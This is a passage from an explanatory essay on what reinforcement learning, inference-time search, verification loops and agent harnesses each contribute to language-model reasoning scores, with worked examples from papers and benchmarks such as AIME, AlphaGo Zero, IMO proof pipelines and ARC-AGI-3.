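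Their main method combines the two models while they write. At every position, both read the same text so far. If their likeliest next tokens are the same, the program samples the next token from the base model. If they differ, it uses the trained model's likeliest token. This happened at about 4% of positions. Zhang and colleagues compared the result with simpler changes to the base model:

| Method | Pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
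|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Power sampling, applied at selected positions | 9.84% | None |
| Response starts with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's likeliest token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| The trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

Full power sampling didn't consistently help on AIME either. It improved the base model on MATH-500, but by only 2.4 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. This contradicts Karan and Du less than it seems to, because much of their 25-point gain disappears when the comparison is with low-temperature sampling. Power sampling also favours the base model's most probable solutions, which is less useful when those solutions are wrong. On AIME it made the model repeat itself more often, and the share of responses without a final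 answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens made ordinary changes to the wording, and about 2% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". Some of those pauses came at useful moments, such as just after the model had added up a total without checking whether it had counted anything twice.

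But adding such words by rule made the base model worse. Its pass@1 fell to 4.48% when the researchers forced it to write "Wait" at places where the trained model often did. The trained model seems to have learned when a check is worth making, or which wording leads to a good next step, and inserting the word by rule couldn't reproduce this.

### Why the shares don't add up

The opening recovers 35% of the gain and the borrowed tokens recover 90.5%. These figures add up to more than 100% because every response with borrowed tokens also began with "Alright". Subtracting the first from the second leaves about 56% for the later replacements, but only when the opening is already there. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the later replacements without it. The later replacements might contribute much less after a different opening, or the opening might matter less if the later replacements would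 have corrected the response anyway. As with the model and the harness in the invented table earlier, the order in which someone adds the parts can change how much each seems to contribute.

The 4% figure can also make the trained model's contribution look smaller than it was. Responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied about 250 of them, and each became part of the text that the base model continued. With these tokens, the responses were almost twice as long as the base model's own. The program also had to run the trained model at every position to find where the two models' choices differed, so the method relied on its predictions even where the base model supplied the token.

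Even with 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved more of the problems (67.5%) than the trained model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%). Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Choosing one model or the other for each whole response gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within a response. Some of what reinforcement learning taught the model was therefore useful without the loss of variety that often comes with such training. But this doesn't prove that the training created new solutions, because the base model may be able to write solutions that didn't appear in its 256 attempts.

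Borrowing the trained model's tokens also recovered most of the gain for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and a 3-billion-weight Llama model on MATH-500, so the pattern isn't limited to one network. But it's uncertain how much of this applies to the strongest commercial models. All three models tested are small and were trained with the same recipe on mathematics problems, and responses in the AIME tests were limited to 8,192 tokens. Developers may train larger models for much longer, and on tasks such as programming with tools, where the base model might never produce a useful sequence of actions by chance.

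Results from small models show that a large gain in accuracy can come from a small share of token choices, but they can't show how much of a frontier model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. Measuring that would require the base and trained versions of the same frontier model, and developers rarely release both.

### Where in the weights the change sits

Comparing the weights before and after training is another way to find out what it added. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) propose that the output projection is the most important component for reasoning, or at least a dominant one. This block of weights in each layer combines the information that attention heads have collected from earlier tokens and passes it on.

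One study compared Qwen models with versions that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. In the models with 14 and 32 billion weights, the output projection had changed at least twice as much as any other component. The study then copied this component from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights into its base model and changed nothing else. The base model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, close to the reasoning model's 23.3%. Copying other components instead reduced the score to zero.

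The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the score rose from two correct answers to six. The swap also stopped helping in models with about 7 billion weights. Shao and Wu suggest that the copied component no longer fitted the surrounding weights, so they tried training larger models with most weights frozen. When they trained the output projections and a few other parts needed for training in a 32-billion-weight model, the model scored 36.7% on AIME, the same as with full training, and came close to the fully trained model on MATH-500. On difficult science questions it scored 52.0%, compared with 59.1% for full training.

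These models all learned by imitating written solutions, not through reinforcement learning, so the results show where imitation can change a network to make it reason better. RLVR might change different weights. Du and colleagues examined models during reinforcement learning and found that the hidden states changed most in the late layers, especially in features related to formatting and the boundaries between steps. But we can't tell from changes in hidden states which weights changed, because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones.

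Knowing exactly where training changed the model wouldn't tell us where the reasoning happens. The output projections contain only about 5% of the weights in the 32-billion-weight model, and training them can help only if the rest of the network already provides something useful for them to combine. Du and colleagues found something similar with a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model greatly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain. The features worked only as part of a longer computation.

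### Does the credit belong to the training?

Perhaps we should look for reasoning in the learning process rather than in the finished network. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, given what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce a great deal of it with enough training data. On this view, any intelligence belongs to the learning process that produced the network's fixed weights.

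Chollet's definition of intelligence is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously favour reinforcement learning. GRPO may need many attempts at thousands of problems to produce a modest gain, which is not very efficient. A finished model can also learn an unfamiliar notation from a few lines in the prompt, without any change to its weights. By Chollet's standard, that would be a small amount of intelligence in the answering system.

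Subbarao Kambhampati gives part of the credit to the verifier, describing post-training as building the verifier's signal into the generator. Before training, a system can generate many answers and use a separate program to reject the wrong ones. After training, the model by itself produces more answers that the program would have accepted. GRPO fits this description well, since whether an attempt gets +1.73 or −0.58 depends only on whether the program accepts it.

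However, the verifier only marks each attempt at 17 × 24 "right" or "wrong". It doesn't suggest splitting 24 into 20 and 4 or show which line contains a mistake, so the network has to produce a good method before the verifier can reward it. And if random rewards can improve some models, the verifier's marks can't account for all of those models' gains.

Both arguments are about where the ability comes from, not what happens when the model uses it. A school may teach a pupil to multiply and mark her work for years, but the pupil does the calculation when she later works out 17 × 24.

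The comparison would fail if the pupil had only memorised the answer book. Her correct answer would then owe more to whoever wrote the book, as Block argued about his conversation machine. But memorisation can't easily explain the results with artificial algebras, because those models were trained on single operations and never on the chains in the test. They had to carry out each chain when they answered.

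## What does searching over many attempts add, and can training absorb it?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that each attempt is more likely to succeed. Inference-time search leaves the weights unchanged and produces several full or partial attempts at the same question. Developers often train a model on what a search found, so the weights can absorb some of what search adds.

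### Voting

Majority voting, in which the harness returns the most common answer from several attempts, is the simplest kind of search. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. Three attempts produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting makes it worse:

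0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%

With 101 attempts, the majority is right about 98% of the time in the first case and about 2% in the second. Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency towards right or wrong answers.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24. If it gives the right answer, 408, in 35% of its attempts and scatters the rest over dozens of wrong numbers, 408 will almost always win a large vote. If it still answers 408 in 35% of its attempts but answers 418 in 45%, a large vote will almost always return 418.

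As with pass@k, these percentages have to describe attempts at a single question. A model that scores 60% on a test because it always answers the same 60% of the questions correctly would gain nothing from voting. Voting helps only on questions where the right answer is the most common one but not the only one. The power sampling that Karan and Du used on base models has a similar limit.

### Choosing with a verifier

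In best-of-N sampling, the harness generates N attempts, a verifier scores each one, and the harness returns the attempt with the highest score. With a perfect verifier, the success rate is simply pass@N, so a model with a 40% chance per attempt succeeds in 78.4% of groups of three. (Such a verifier would be pointless for a yes/no question, because it would already have the answer. It's useful when a solution is easier to check than to find.)

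The verifier adds information that counting the answers doesn't provide, but its mistakes matter a lot when correct attempts are rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 proofs are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 80 correct proofs and 90 wrong ones, so an accepted proof is more likely to be wrong than right. If it accepted only 1% of the wrong proofs, about 90% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

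Some verifiers get their information from outside the network, such as a program that runs code against tests or checks a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. When a model checks its own proofs, the information comes from the same weights that wrote them. Self-checking can still help, because a network may be better at detecting a mistake than at avoiding it.

Mathematical results aren't always easy to check from outside the model. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark built from open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, notes that most open problems call for a general proof rather than an object that a program can simply test. The benchmark supplies a Lean version of each conjecture so that a program can check a formal proof, but a proof in ordinary language still needs a human or AI reader.

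### Go with and without search

Tree search compares partial solutions. The program extends several branches, spends more effort on the promising ones and goes back when a branch looks bad. Go allows an unusually clean measurement of what search adds, because the same network can play with or without it.

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), has one network. It takes a board position and returns a probability P for each move and a value v, which estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs many simulations:

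1. It starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree it has built so far. At each position it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move, and U is proportional to P / (1 + N), where N is the number of times it has tried the move. U therefore favours moves that have a high probability but few visits.
2. When it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated, it runs the network once to get new move probabilities and a value.
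3. It adds 1 to N for every move on the path and updates the averages.
4. After the last simulation, it chooses a move according to how often it visited each one.

AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. The network alone, which played its most probable move without searching, had a rating of 3,055. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games. If the scale holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full system.

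The two players had identical weights, so the search accounts for the whole 2,130-point difference between them, but it couldn't have produced that difference alone because it depends on the network for every evaluation. In Go, a search program can also use the rules to determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end, which isn't possible in most problems. Formal mathematics comes close, because Lean can check each step. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) tested AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing Lean proofs, with tree searches of 1,000 and 16,000 simulations per problem.

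Silver and colleagues also used the search to train the network. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and training adjusted the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and π is the move probabilities produced by the search. The first term pulls the network's value towards the result, the second pulls its move probabilities, p, towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights, θ, small. The network thus learns to predict which move the search would choose, without running the search. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which provides better targets for the next round.

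Training absorbed a lot of search in this way. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 when searching with 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong without search. Search still added 2,130 points to that network's rating, because a better network also makes search more effective.

### Checking and revising proofs

A loop that generates, checks and revises can make use of criticism in words as well as scores. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built one for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students with six problems worth seven points each. The loop works as follows:

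1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with instructions to act as a grader, goes through the solution and lists errors and gaps.
4. In an optional step, it reviews the list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a solution that passes five checks and rejects one that keeps having serious problems.

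The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The evaluation group MathArena had tested the same models by letting each write 32 solutions per problem and select the best one, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

Huang and Yang overstate their result when they claim that this comparison isolates the contribution of their pipeline, because they ran the loop as many times as needed and didn't give the two methods equal computing power. Their early solutions to two problems also used hints, such as to try induction, although the system later solved both without hints, with more computation. MathArena's test of their code is more convincing. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it.

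Part of this gain may come from additional serial compute rather than from checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all in step 1. Step 2 let it use up to 32,768 more. A model that can write a longer chain of thought might get the same additional compute without a loop.

The phrase "the model alone" can also be misleading, because some products already contain a search. Google describes Gemini's Deep Think mode as exploring several ideas in parallel. On *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of proof problems from theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30.3% and Gemini 3.1 DeepThink scored 52%. Parallel search may explain part of the difference, but the two versions may also differ in training.

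Google DeepMind's Aletheia adds another loop around Deep Think, with separate roles for generating, verifying and revising. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 95.1% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a collection of olympiad-style proof problems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved six of ten research problems in the FirstProof challenge, according to most of the experts who assessed the solutions, though they disagreed about one of the six. Both results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the outer loop added to Deep Think.

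NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in more detail. The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the original, one with further supervised training and one with further reinforcement learning. It wrote 384 proofs for each problem. The two versions with further training each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were favourable. Otherwise, it used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, for up to eight rounds. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

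On 30 test problems worth 210 points, making more attempts with the same version of the model helped little. Moshkov and colleagues doubled the reinforcement-learning version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 per problem, and the score of its top-ranked proofs rose from 135 to 139. When they instead spent about the same number of tokens on 64 attempts by the supervised version, the score rose to 159. The supervised version could solve problems that the reinforcement-learning version rarely solved.

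Repeating a check has limits too. On a sample of 300 proofs, the requirement for 16 favourable judgments let through about 1% of the incorrect ones but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Moshkov and colleagues accept this trade-off because the system can still revise or submit a rejected proof, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search. But one accepted proof was invalid, even though all three versions had approved it eight times each.

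If the 24 judgments had made independent mistakes, even a verifier that missed half of all errors would approve an invalid proof all 24 times only about once in 17 million tries. But the versions shared a blind spot, and repeated judging amplifies a shared tendency just as voting does. The same thing happened on Problems 3 and 6 at the IMO, where the system's verifier and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 all gave too much credit to proofs that the official graders awarded one point each.

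### Training a model on a record of the search

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether training can absorb a search. They put a base model inside a search procedure and recorded its steps. They then trained a student model to write out such a record by itself, ending in an answer. The teacher was the base model and the search procedure together.

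One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, here on a grid of 5 × 5 squares. One teacher used A* search, which repeatedly explores the position with the lowest

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves so far and h is the distance from the box to the target. It considered only the two moves that the base model rated most probable. Another teacher used backtracking. After each proposed move, it estimated how likely the base model was to finish the puzzle from there. If a move lowered that chance from 80% to 20%, the program undid it with a probability of 75%.

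A student of the same size as the base model never matched its teacher. Students trained from scratch did worse than the base model, while those that started from the base model ended up at about its level. Once the mix contained enough ordinary solutions, adding more of them, using 20 times as many records and training for longer made little difference.

One version of the backtracking teacher estimated the chance of success at each step by having the base model finish the puzzle up to 1,000 times. The student had no such estimates when answering, so it had to predict them as well as replace the search procedure.

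Larger students did better. With backtracking, the largest ones became more accurate than the teacher. With A*, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students grew, but none matched the teacher's accuracy. Gai and colleagues conclude that the smaller students lacked the capacity to carry out the search. The results fit that explanation, but larger networks can also be easier to train, and the researchers trained the students only by imitation. Reinforcement learning would have trained the students on their own mistakes.

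They found a similar gap in competition mathematics. Their procedure here, Branching, arranges calls to the model in a tree. Each call at the bottom attempts the problem, and each call above reads several solutions and writes a new one, without a separate verifier. With four branches at each point and three levels below the top, this takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls.

Qwen3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion weights, solved roughly 31% of the problems in a single attempt and 43.6% with the 85-call tree. Students of the same size, trained on records of such trees, levelled off at about 36% when they wrote a single response, keeping around two fifths of the gain. Training more of the student's weights helped only slightly, but a student with 4 billion weights scored higher than the original model did with the tree.

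This last result is hard to interpret because the 4-billion-weight model may already have been better at mathematics than the teacher before it saw any records. If so, it could overtake the teacher without learning the procedure. Gai and colleagues also ran the smaller model with its thinking mode switched off, and a long chain of thought might have provided some of the same benefit as the extra calls.

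### Is there a path from A to B?

Gai and colleagues also prove that, if a standard conjecture holds, a single forward pass can't carry out some searches. Their example is the one-way-street problem from the discussion of forward passes, in which a program has a map and must decide whether any route leads from A to B. In their version, the model only answers questions about single streets, such as whether one runs directly from A to C, which it can do by looking up one entry in a table.

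Suppose there are five places, and the only streets are A→C, A→D, D→E and E→B. Breadth-first search finds the route as follows:

1. The harness checks for streets from A to each of the other four places. The model confirms those to C and D.
2. The harness checks for streets from C and D to the places it hasn't reached yet, B and E. The model confirms only D→E.
3. The harness checks for a street from E to B, and the model confirms it. There is a path.

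This takes nine calls, each needing only a lookup. For N places, the search takes at most N² calls. The harness only has to store which places it has reached and which it still has to explore from.

A student without the harness has to decide from the whole map whether there is a path. A network that stays within TC0 probably can't do this for every map in one pass. This limit rests on the conjecture that TC0 doesn't contain all of NL, the class of problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it's allowed to guess. The path problem is in NL because the machine can guess one street at a time and remember only where it is and how many streets it has followed. It's also one of the hardest problems in NL, so if any problem in NL is outside TC0, the path problem is too.

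Giving the student a very short chain of thought doesn't help. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the number of possible chains grows only polynomially. For example, there are only 1,024 chains of ten symbols drawn from an alphabet of two. A circuit can check every chain at once to see whether any valid one ends in "yes". This adds just two layers, so the calculation stays within TC0.

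A longer chain of thought avoids the limit because the student can write down the places it has reached and read the list back, as the harness does. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a reasoning model that can write enough steps. A larger model can also avoid the limit, but only if it has more layers for larger maps. Each extra round of layers could then double the length of the routes it covers, much like combining the cup instructions in pairs.

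The theorem explains the experiments only indirectly, because it covers students that write almost nothing, while the students in the experiments wrote out long records. In the path example, the model does so little that most of the credit should go to the breadth-first search program and whoever wrote it. The model contributed much more in the mathematics experiment, because each call produced a whole solution.

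### When training can take over from search

Training absorbs search most easily when the search is short. In the mathematics experiment, same-sized students recovered most of the gain from small trees, but did badly with trees of three levels. Gai and colleagues also tried a simple rule on a bracket-matching task, deleting the last four tokens and generating them again whenever a verifier flagged a mistake. On sequences like those in training, the best student was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the base model and 99.6% for the teacher with a perfect verifier. When the mix of brackets changed, the student's accuracy was 68.0% at best and the teacher's was 87.3%.

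For longer searches, the student needs to write out intermediate steps. In an arithmetic task with 20 operations, a small network matched its accuracy inside a search only after it was trained to write at least 19 of the 20 steps. Some searches are too long to write out in full. Gai and colleagues tried Branching with QED-Nano, a 4-billion-weight model trained to write olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls brought no clear improvement. A tree of 40 calls did, but its full record would have taken about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model could process at once.

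AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by training its network to predict which moves a search of 1,600 simulations would favour, without reproducing the simulations themselves. This works to the extent that the search results follow patterns the network can recognise in one pass.

NVIDIA's experiments show how training can save search without making it unnecessary. The supervised version of Nemotron learned from about 415,000 examples of writing, checking and revising proofs, all from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moshkov and colleagues then ran each version separately on the 30 test problems, where it wrote, judged and revised its own proofs. The table gives points out of 210:

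| Proofs counted | Original | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in round 1 | 34 | 70 | 47 |
| Accepted by round 4 | 114 | 126 | 137 |
| Accepted by round 8 | 145 | 147 | 152 |
| Best proof for every problem after round 8 | 162 | 165 | 180 |

Supervised training doubled the score after one round of revision, but after eight rounds the original model had almost caught up. So the training mostly helped the model reach sooner what it could otherwise have reached by revising. Reinforcement learning helped less at first and more at the end. Each version was run once on 30 problems and used its own judgments to decide when to stop, so small differences may not mean much.

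Training can't absorb information that becomes available only when the system checks a particular answer. A network can learn to predict whether a new program will pass its tests, and good predictions avoid many failed attempts. But running the tests can still reveal a mistake that the network would miss however often it checked its own work.

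## How much of the result comes from the harness and its tools?

Running a program's tests is one of several jobs a harness can do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six: presenting the outside world to the model, choosing what goes into its input, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing results and checking the work. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, changing how the harness stored a model's earlier text nearly tripled the model's score.

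### A game with a short memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems with puzzles that people find easy. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score compares the player's efficiency with a human baseline, so a model that needs too many actions loses points even if it finishes.

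OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test, though it had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames much of this on two features of the official harness:

- After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.
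- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

Suppose the model works out from its first 30 moves that a door opens only while a red tile is covered, and plans four moves to get through. After the first of those moves, the plan is gone. Unless the rule is in a note, the model has to work it out again from the list of past moves, which it may not be able to do once the harness has deleted the early ones. The weights can't preserve the rule either, because they don't change during the game.

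OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, so the harness doesn't have to delete the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

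OpenAI reports final scores only for the two settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also had an interest in showing that the low official score wasn't due to the model. But ARC Prize later also found a large difference with a newer model.

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses on its semi-private games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward visible notes of its own choosing. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the private reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

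| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter was also cheaper at every level. At maximum effort, the runs cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 without it.

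Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the harness mattered more than the effort setting. That is true of these scores, but they don't show that Astra solved the games without reasoning. Even at "none", the model runs a forward pass for every token, can write visible text, and accumulates a record of each move and its result. In a game with hundreds of moves, it has many chances to work things out.

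The bottom row also suggests that the adapter's effect didn't come only from retained reasoning. If Astra wrote no private reasoning at "none", the adapter had none to preserve, and the 61.5-point difference must have come from something else, probably a fuller record of the game.

Astra unexpectedly did better at "none" than at "low" in the Standard harness. Perhaps at "none" it wrote its working in visible text, which it could carry forward as notes, while at "low" it did some of the working in private reasoning, which was then lost. That would fit Ronacher's report of models that wrote their working into a command-line tool when their thinking was switched off. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference and gives only one score per setting, so chance could also have contributed.

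### Did the harness add an ability or restore one?

One reading is that the adapter added something that Astra lacks. The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. When OpenAI published its own results in July, ARC Prize defended the standard approach as a fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. On this reading, Astra lost points because it took poor notes, and taking good notes is part of reasoning well.

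The best evidence for this reading is that models can improve a lot without the adapter. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the test must be measuring something about the model.

The other reading is that the Standard harness removed a memory the model normally has. OpenAI says it trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation, and that ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, work the same way. A model trained this way has had little reason to copy its plans into separate notes. Its low score may therefore show how well it plays without the memory it was trained with.

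This second reading better explains the gain. The adapter contained no rules, maps or strategies for the games. It preserved the record of the game and the text that the model had generated from it. But the first reading is right that the model couldn't have preserved this material without help. The harness helped cause the gain by storing reasoning that came from the model.

An experiment could test whether the gap comes from poor note-taking or from the loss of private reasoning. Researchers could insert the summaries that Astra produced with the adapter into the Standard harness as notes. If Astra's score rose to nearly 100%, the problem would be that it doesn't write such notes for itself. If the score stayed near 62.7%, the summaries would be missing something that the model needs. Training a model in the Standard harness would also show whether the gap comes from unfamiliarity with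 that harness.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did too. The two results differ in both the model and the harness. If the model is upgraded first, it accounts for 54.9 of the 92.1 points and the harness for the other 37.2. As with the invented scores earlier, the shares could be different if the harness is upgraded first. To find out, ARC Prize would have to test GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapter on the same games.

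Harnesses can help other companies' models too. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. These results aren't quite comparable, because a model can clear a level inefficiently and still score low.

### Changing the model and the harness separately

Testing one model in two harnesses can't show whether a better model would make more difference than a better harness. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and the harness on tasks from professional work, such as extracting figures from company accounts or programming a machine tool. They measured the share of tasks that each combination completed in full.

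Researchers ran twelve models in the same harness, OpenClaw, and the results ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. The spread was 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 across five harnesses and 7.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 across three. They conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice among well-engineered harnesses.

That ratio partly reflects how many models and harnesses they compared. A larger group usually has a wider range, as the heights of twelve people usually do compared with the heights of three. If model and harness scores followed bell curves with the same spread, the range among twelve would average 1.4 times the range among five and 1.9 times the range among three. After this adjustment, the model has about 2.4 times the effect of the harness for GPT-5.5, but only 1.2 times for Claude Opus 4.7.

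In the main results, the harness mattered much more for GPT-5.4, which completed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in a simplified version of OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 0.6 percentage points in OpenClaw and by 16.8 in Codex, a gap as large as the one between the best and worst of the twelve models. In Codex, GPT-5.4 used about an eighth as many tokens as GPT-5.5, so it may often have stopped too early.

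Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, crossed models and harnesses more systematically. They ran each combination four times on every task, with the same tool permissions and resource limits. The harnesses made a huge difference on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long inputs. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
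|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 20.7 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 50.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 8.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8.7 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 |

MiniMax M3 was the worst of the four models in Pi CLI and the best in Codex CLI, so testing in only one of these harnesses would give a badly wrong ranking for the other. Yet on a set of 45 programming problems, MiniMax M3 scored higher with OpenCode (62.8) than with Codex CLI (30.6).

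On VitaBench, where the model handles conversations with customers, switching harnesses changed MiniMax M3's score by only 5.9 points and Kimi K2.7's by 4.1. It makes sense that harnesses differ more on LOCA-Bench, because with long inputs the result depends more on how the harness selects and stores information. A better memory helps less when the task fits easily into the model's input.

How much a harness helps also depends on the model, which may be too weak to use what the harness offers or strong enough not to need it. Improvements are also hard to detect when scores are already near the maximum. Changing Astra's effort level moved its score by up to 45.2 points in the Standard harness but by no more than 3.2 with the adapter, where there was hardly any room left to improve.

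### Failures that aren't failures of reasoning

Some harness effects have little to do with how well the model solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues separately measured how often a run ended normally with a result the grading program could use. On AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which models choose from a library of skills and produce files, MiniMax M3 scored 36.4 with Codex CLI. Just over a third of its runs ended normally with a usable result, and those averaged about 95. It lost most of its points on runs that broke off or didn't deliver a usable result.

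A model can also score higher in a harness where fewer of its runs end properly. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, Kimi K2.7 ended nearly every run properly in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI but scored only about 12 in each. In OpenCode it ended 88% of runs properly and scored 70.4.

Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote that it was about to act and then didn't. This happened in 40.5% of its Pi CLI runs and 6.75% of its Codex CLI runs, and never in the other two harnesses. But these failures explain little of the low scores, since the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness.

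### Plans, checks and a program that plays Battleship

A harness can also do work that looks much more like reasoning than storage does. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built one in layers for a version of Battleship. The player has 40 shots and 15 questions to find ships on an 8 × 8 grid, and some of the answers are wrong.

The first layer keeps 500 guesses about where the ships are and fires at the square that contains a ship in the most guesses. The second adds planning by estimating, before each turn, how much every possible shot or question would narrow down the guesses. If a ship could be in many places, firing at one of them is little better than chance, while a question about a region could rule out many at once. The third layer revises the plan by fixed rules when predictions keep failing, and the fourth lets a small language model make some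 of the revisions.

| System | Turns that use a language model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses only | 0% | 50.0% |
| With planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| With planning and rules for revision | 0% | 55.6% |
| With planning and some revisions by a model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 29.6% |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 77.8% |

Planning raised the share of games won by 24.1 points without using a language model. The 95% confidence intervals of the first two systems overlap slightly (37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%), although Jung and Son say they don't. A difference this large over 54 games is still unlikely to be due to chance. The later drop is harder to interpret because the third layer also changed the rules for asking questions.

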